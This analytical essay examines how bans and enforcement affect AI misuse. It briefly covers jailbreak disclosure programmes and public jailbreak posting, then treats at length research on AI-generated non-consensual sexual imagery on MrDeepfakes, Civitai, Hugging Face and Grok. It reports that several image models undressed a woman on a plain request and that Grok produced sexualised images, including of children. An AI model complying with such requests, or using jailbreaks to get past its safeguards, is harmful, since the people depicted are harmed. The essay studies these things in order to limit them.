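Vendors now give jailbreakers reasons to report privately. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, it announced a $500,000 challenge for people who found and reported new risks in the models. Pliny published instead, which Dataconomy thought probably reduced the chance of a prize. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws. Its announcement mentioned no payment, but said Anthropic was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

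These programmes give specialists an alternative to posting on a forum, but they don't yet seem to have replaced it. Pliny again went public with the Fable 5 claims in June 2026, ten months after passing up the usual route to OpenAI's reward. One famous jailbreaker's choices are weak evidence of what others do, and the vendors' announcements contain no figures on how many reports they receive, how quickly they fix weaknesses or how often they reject reports as trivial. Without such figures, a drop in public posts could mean either that people had started reporting to vendors or that they had moved to private groups.

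Outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak has been reported to the vendor or is circulating on an invitation-only server, but the vendor learns about it only in the first case. Reddit's ban removed a public place to post jailbreaks but gave members no particular reason to contact OpenAI.

Most people in Grosse and Ebert's survey would have no use for a reporting programme. Someone who got a chatbot to write a gory scene has probably discovered nothing new and may not think of the chatbot's response as a flaw. The programmes suit people with an original method and the patience to document it. Even they may want recognition from other jailbreakers more than money, given how much the early community cared about credit.

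Vendors could recognize people who find jailbreaks by letting them publish under their own names after the vendor has fixed the problem. This is common with software flaws, and it would give the public a record of what went wrong without giving attackers a working method. It would be riskier for models than for software, because people may still learn from a fixed jailbreak how to look for the next one, and it would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Finders of jailbreaks for those models would have to leave out the details permanently or accept that some readers will use them.

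## What happened when deepfake sites and models were banned

Bans on synthetic non-consensual imagery (sexual images of real people made with AI without their consent) are the best-measured test of whether enforcement reduces AI misuse or moves it elsewhere. Within about a month in the spring of 2025, the U.S. Congress passed a law against publishing such images, the best-known website for them closed, and a major model host banned models of real people.

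*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts how Reddit closed r/deepfakes in February 2018. Members of the forum had used AI to put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. After the ban, many members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes and made up much of its early membership. The site grew to more than 650,000 users.

### The closure of MrDeepfakes

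On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. MrDeepfakes shut down on May 5 after losing its service provider. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the Act.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied the aftermath by counting weekly posts on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board with minimal moderation. They call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there.

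Website A is a large forum for sexual images with a section for fakes. Website B is an image board where users file posts under categories such as "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities". On 4chan, the researchers counted posts on a board for adult requests. They labelled the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts, and 86% asked for synthetic non-consensual imagery. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

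### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A rise in posts after the closure could reflect growth across the whole site. To account for this, the researchers used the synthetic control method, which compares the deepfake section with a weighted blend of other pornography categories on the same site. Software chooses the weights so that the blend matches the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. The blend's later course estimates what would have happened in the deepfake section without the vote and the closure.

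Suppose a deepfake section received 130 posts a week before the vote, while two other categories received 100 and 200. A blend of 70% of the first and 30% of the second also gives 130 (70 + 60). After the vote, the first category rose to 110 and the second fell to 180, so the blend gives 131 (77 + 54). If the deepfake section rose to 160, the estimated effect is 29 extra posts a week. The real calculation fits the blend over many weeks, using dozens of categories.

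A gap like this could also arise by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation for each ordinary category as if the law had targeted it. They then ranked all the categories by how far each departed from its blend after the vote, relative to how well the two had matched before. On Website A, the fakes section ranked first of 27. If nothing special had happened to it, it would have had a 1 in 27 chance of ranking first (*p* = 0.037).

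| Site and category | Average weekly posts, compared with the estimate | Placebo rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes section | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The extra posts over the 23 weeks after the vote equal roughly 23% of everything posted in Website A's fakes section during the study, about 15% for the 4chan board and 5% for Website B's AI category. The number of newly active contributors (people who had not posted for two months) also rose, by about 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI category.

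The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. With only ten categories, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.1. The researchers counted the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but it does not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The changes in Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories were well within the range expected by chance.

### How much of the rise the closure can explain

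Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites, but the size of the increase is a problem for this explanation. An earlier count that they cite found 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes, or about 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. It also had about 2,600 extra contributors over the 23 weeks, more than the total counted on MrDeepfakes.

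Much of the increase probably came from people who had never posted on MrDeepfakes, though some of them may have watched videos there. The comparison is inexact because MrDeepfakes was probably busier than its average when it closed, and the sites count posts differently.

The timing also doesn't fully match these events, because posts on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, before MrDeepfakes closed or the House voted. The researchers reran the analysis from March 16, the deadline for websites to assess their risk of illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. The weekly gap hardly changed, at 763 posts, but the measure of how sharply the section diverged from its estimate rose eightfold. Users may have moved in anticipation of new laws, or something unrelated may have drawn them to the site.

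On Website B, posts in the AI category fell slightly until mid-June, then rose. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25 after an incident and came back three days before the vote. Activity on its request board was below the estimate before the outage and above it afterwards, so the outage itself may have changed who was posting.

Better AI tools could have produced much the same pattern without any law or closure. The comparison categories are largely ordinary pornography, which gains little from better image generators, so a blend of them can't predict how fast AI images would have spread without the law or closure. Website B's "AI-generated" category can also include pictures of people who don't exist. The two categories there that more clearly involve real people showed no significant change, although users may have stopped choosing those labels.

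The study also can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of MrDeepfakes closing. The prospect of prison could have deterred some people, while the closure could have sent others to the remaining sites. If AI tools were increasing activity at the same time, the law might even have slowed the rise.

The data are much better evidence that the two events did not cause a large fall in posting on these sites. None of the five categories declined significantly, and the researchers found no sign that the sites were removing images. But the researchers counted posts and contributors, not views. When MrDeepfakes closed, its videos went offline, which may have helped the women in them even if people were posting more pictures of other women elsewhere.

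### Models of real people on Civitai

The model host Civitai distributed tools for making images, rather than finished images as MrDeepfakes did. Most of the models on Civitai are adapters, small add-on files that let a general image model produce a particular style, object or face. A user can make an adapter on a home computer from a modest number of photographs.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They also examined 2,083 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and 96% of these depicted women. Not everyone depicted was a celebrity in the usual sense, as one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Nearly half of the uploaders had shared only one such model, but one had uploaded 975.

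*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) reached a similar count using a different label. Civitai had flagged 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total, as likenesses of a real person, and Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 different people among them.

Not every download led to a sexual image. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude". But uploaders had good reason to avoid these tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual portrayals of real people on its own pages. It allowed models that could produce such images on a user's computer, as long as the sample pictures weren't sexual.

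### Paid requests and missing notices

Civitai users could also offer a reward, called a bounty, to anyone who made the model or picture they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for a likeness of a real person, and 289 of those targeted women.

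On such requests, Civitai was supposed to display a notice allowing only non-sexual, non-commercial images and explaining how the person could ask for the request to be removed. The notice appeared on 86% of the requests without sexual content but on only 14 of the 24 sexually explicit ones (58%). Civitai's own rules prohibited all 24 explicit requests.

Other users sometimes moderated requests that Civitai had neglected. When several of them questioned the ethics of one request, the person who had posted it replied that the photographs showed the poster's wife. The commenters couldn't verify this or ask her. Community members who object to an image that looks wrong can't establish whether someone outside the conversation has consented.

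Civitai banned bounties for content depicting real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting them. A fifth of the requesters made 56% of the requests, so Civitai might have stopped many of them by acting against a few dozen accounts.

### The ban of May 2025 and the archive

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited pressure from payment firms and new laws in the United States and Europe. The outlet, which had reported on abuse of the site for years, expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of deepfakes, "at least temporarily".

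Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models. The delay was fair to people with harmless projects to save, but it also gave others time to copy everything. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when Civitai first hinted at changes, and they sped up after the announcement.

By July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The archivists gave them bland names, so a search for a celebrity there did not find them. A separate website listed which file was which.

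Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, so about a tenth had reappeared on Hugging Face by then. That is much less displacement than the headline suggests, and the copies would have been harder for a beginner to find than the originals. But the archivists were still adding files, and people presumably saved the most popular models first. Nobody knows how many copies remain on private computers, where each can produce any number of images.

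Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 models of real people in their Hugging Face sample. They considered Hugging Face's rules stricter than Civitai's because Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. 404 Media, however, found no explicit ban on models of real people in those rules. Whichever interpretation is right, the archivists chose a host that was not looking for these files.

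Hugging Face could have looked for copies of the deleted models without evaluating each model it hosted. Civitai identified every file by a digital fingerprint, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models' fingerprints. The archivists' website let visitors search by fingerprint, so the copies were evidently identical to the originals. If the list had been shared, Hugging Face could have blocked the copies on upload, much as companies block known images of child abuse. Uploaders could have evaded the block by altering the files slightly, but each alteration would have made the archive harder to use.

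Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found dozens of other models on the site made explicitly for pornographic images of female celebrities, which breached the company's ban on nonconsensual sexual content.

### What people asked for on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also runs models for people who don't want to download them. Any user can set up a Space, a small web application that runs a model on Hugging Face's computers and lets visitors use it from a browser. In this role the company resembles a vendor, because the requests pass through its system.

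In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested these applications for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. They first had a language model read the code of the most popular Spaces for generating images and video. Only 3% of these Spaces contained any check on their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves refused harmful requests, so the researchers tested nine leading image-editing models on a picture of a woman who did not exist. Seven undressed her in response to a single plain request, without a jailbreak.

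The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people wanted. They did not advertise the Spaces for sexual use, and every visitor received an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all | 790 |
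| Requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual requests that targeted a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

These figures count requests, and the researchers kept no information about who made them. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. A model sorted the requests, although people checked a sample of its decisions. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share of abusive requests were half the reported figure, running such a service without filters would be hard to defend.

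Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. This fits the requests on 4chan, and *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, also describes a spread from celebrities to ordinary people. Civitai's ban did little for ordinary victims. An adapter is useful for making many pictures of someone famous, but a general image-editing model can make a fake nude of a classmate from one photograph. The model contains nothing about her, so a host can't find it by searching for names.

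Bouchaud and Semenzin shared their findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of its feedback. On July 30, 2026, two days after the report came out, the U.S. Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking the company how it reviewed Spaces. By August 5, AI Forensics had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images, according to an update of that date to its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). A small non-profit built the prototype within weeks, which weakens any argument that there are too many Spaces to check.

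### Comparing the points of control

Ding and colleagues drew on more than 100 sources to map 11 kinds of technology that support synthetic non-consensual imagery, from training data to payment systems. Somebody could intervene at each of these, but most interventions so far have left an obvious alternative open.

| Who can act | What they have done | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Stability AI filtered sexual images from the training data for one model | The older, unfiltered model |
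| Model hosts | Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people | Saved copies and other hosts |
| Infrastructure firms | A provider withdrew from MrDeepfakes | Larger sites with other suppliers |
| Payment firms | Several pressed Civitai to change its rules | Free tools and cryptocurrency |
| App stores | Apple and Google removed dozens of "nudify" apps | Websites that do the same |
| Lawmakers | Congress required platforms to remove reported images | Making an image and keeping it |

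#### Developers

The developer's choices come first, and for open-weight models they are the hardest to correct later. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's family of open-weight image models. The first, released in 2022, was trained on web data that included pornography. Stability AI filtered out adult content for the second but seems to have dropped this approach for the third, SDXL.

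On Civitai, searches for explicit images returned at least 179,000 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, 128 for the second and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Filtering the second generation's training data appears to have worked, but part of the drop occurred because few people used that generation at all. For every 100 ordinary variants, the second generation had about 20 explicit ones, compared with 49 for the first generation and 69 for SDXL.

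The ratios also imply that the second generation had only about 900 ordinary variants, compared with roughly 76,000 for the first. Users had complained about the filtering, and they could keep using the older model. The filter would have done more good in the first release, because a developer that makes its own model much less useful for abuse has little effect on total abuse if a comparable unfiltered model is already available.

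Developers of video models are now making the same choice. Kamachee and colleagues reviewed the precautions reported by the developers of ten popular open-weight video models. Five licences prohibited non-consensual sexual images, but no developer reported releasing a model in stages or training it to lose the ability to make sexual content. Alibaba reported filtering its training data, yet its models were among the most popular for explicit video, and outsiders can't tell why the filter failed without details of it.

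Misuse can also happen when a vendor keeps its model on its own servers. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images an hour, including images of children. On January 9, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, but free users could still use the same model through Grok's website and app. xAI could have refused all of these requests at once, but it had chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors.

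#### App stores and search engines

App stores and search engines can do the most to deter people who are only curious. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Together, the apps had more than 700 million downloads, although many people may have wanted them for something else. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after journalists asked about them. Apple can also pressure vendors. NBC reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store.

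Search engines have done less. In an audit of 6,000 Google searches that combined a public figure's name with the word "deepfake", more than 99% returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. In 2025 the attorneys general of 47 states asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to warn people who search for deepfake tools and steer them elsewhere.

Kamachee and colleagues defend such partial barriers against the objection that the tools are already available. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the files. The comparison is imperfect because fake nudes of a classmate, unlike pirated films, have no legal substitute. But many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill, and a failed search may stop some of them.

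The barriers will do less to stop the people who supply other users. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that technically skilled offenders gravitate towards certain communities, such as 4chan. These offenders don't need an app store, and one of them can make a tool or fulfil a request for many users who couldn't do it themselves.

#### Payment and infrastructure firms

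Payment firms have the clearest record of changing a host's rules. Civitai allowed models of real people through more than two years of critical reporting and academic study, then banned them when its ability to take card payments was at risk. But payment firms act to protect their own business, and they aren't accountable to the victims or to the users of the sites they pressure. They could just as easily cut off lawful sexual content made with everyone's consent.

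They also have no leverage over people who work for free, such as the strangers who fulfil requests on 4chan. Commercial "nudify" services are more vulnerable because they have revenue to lose. Journalists at Indicator, an outlet that investigates online deception, estimated their combined revenue at more than $36 million. Of 85 such sites in the same investigation, 62 relied on Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or delivery, and 53 let people log in with a Google account. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google could therefore disrupt most of this trade in a day. The sites would look for other suppliers, but they would probably lose customers in the meantime.

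### The law since May 2026

Most laws on synthetic non-consensual imagery punish the person who makes or shares it. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly regulated a technology company. Tennessee's law targets tools designed to make such imagery, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the developer of any image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A general image-editing model that undresses people on request might therefore be covered by Arkansas's law but not Tennessee's.

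Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which xAI is challenging, prohibits websites and apps from letting users nudify images at all. The ban covers the service people use, but not the underlying model.

The data from the three sites end almost eight months before the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty began in May 2026, so they can show how people reacted to the prospect of the law but not whether removal works.

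The three sites were likely to respond very differently to the new duty. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro reported in early 2026 that Website A seemed to ignore all removal requests and offered no way to make one. Its hosting records pointed to Belize, which may put it beyond the practical reach of U.S. regulators. Website B generally appeared to comply. 4chan explained how to file a request, but its posts disappear within days anyway, so an image has often done harm before the victim finds it. The duty will probably help most on large platforms that already have staff to handle complaints.

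Britain has had similar trouble with foreign sites. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan under the Online Safety Act, and 4chan challenged Ofcom's authority over it. Website B promised to obey the Act's age-check rules while encouraging visitors to use software that hides their country.

The European Union's planned ban covers AI systems designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against creating such images. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament gave the ban its final approval on June 16, 2026, with a start date of December 2. In July, the legislation still needed formal adoption by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. If the Council adopted it in time, the ban is only days old and nobody can have measured its effect yet.

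The clause on safeguards could matter more than the ban on purpose-built apps, because it would also apply to general models and the services that run them. Almost none of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics tested would have met the safeguard requirement. Regulators may first have to decide whether Hugging Face or the user who set up the Space is responsible for meeting it.

Britain is also taking steps against the apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. In 2025 Hawkins and colleagues noted that the Online Safety Act covered sharing a deepfake but not making one, and that the government intended to criminalize creating sexually explicit ones. Police could then act against someone who never posts the image, but they would still have to find out that it exists.
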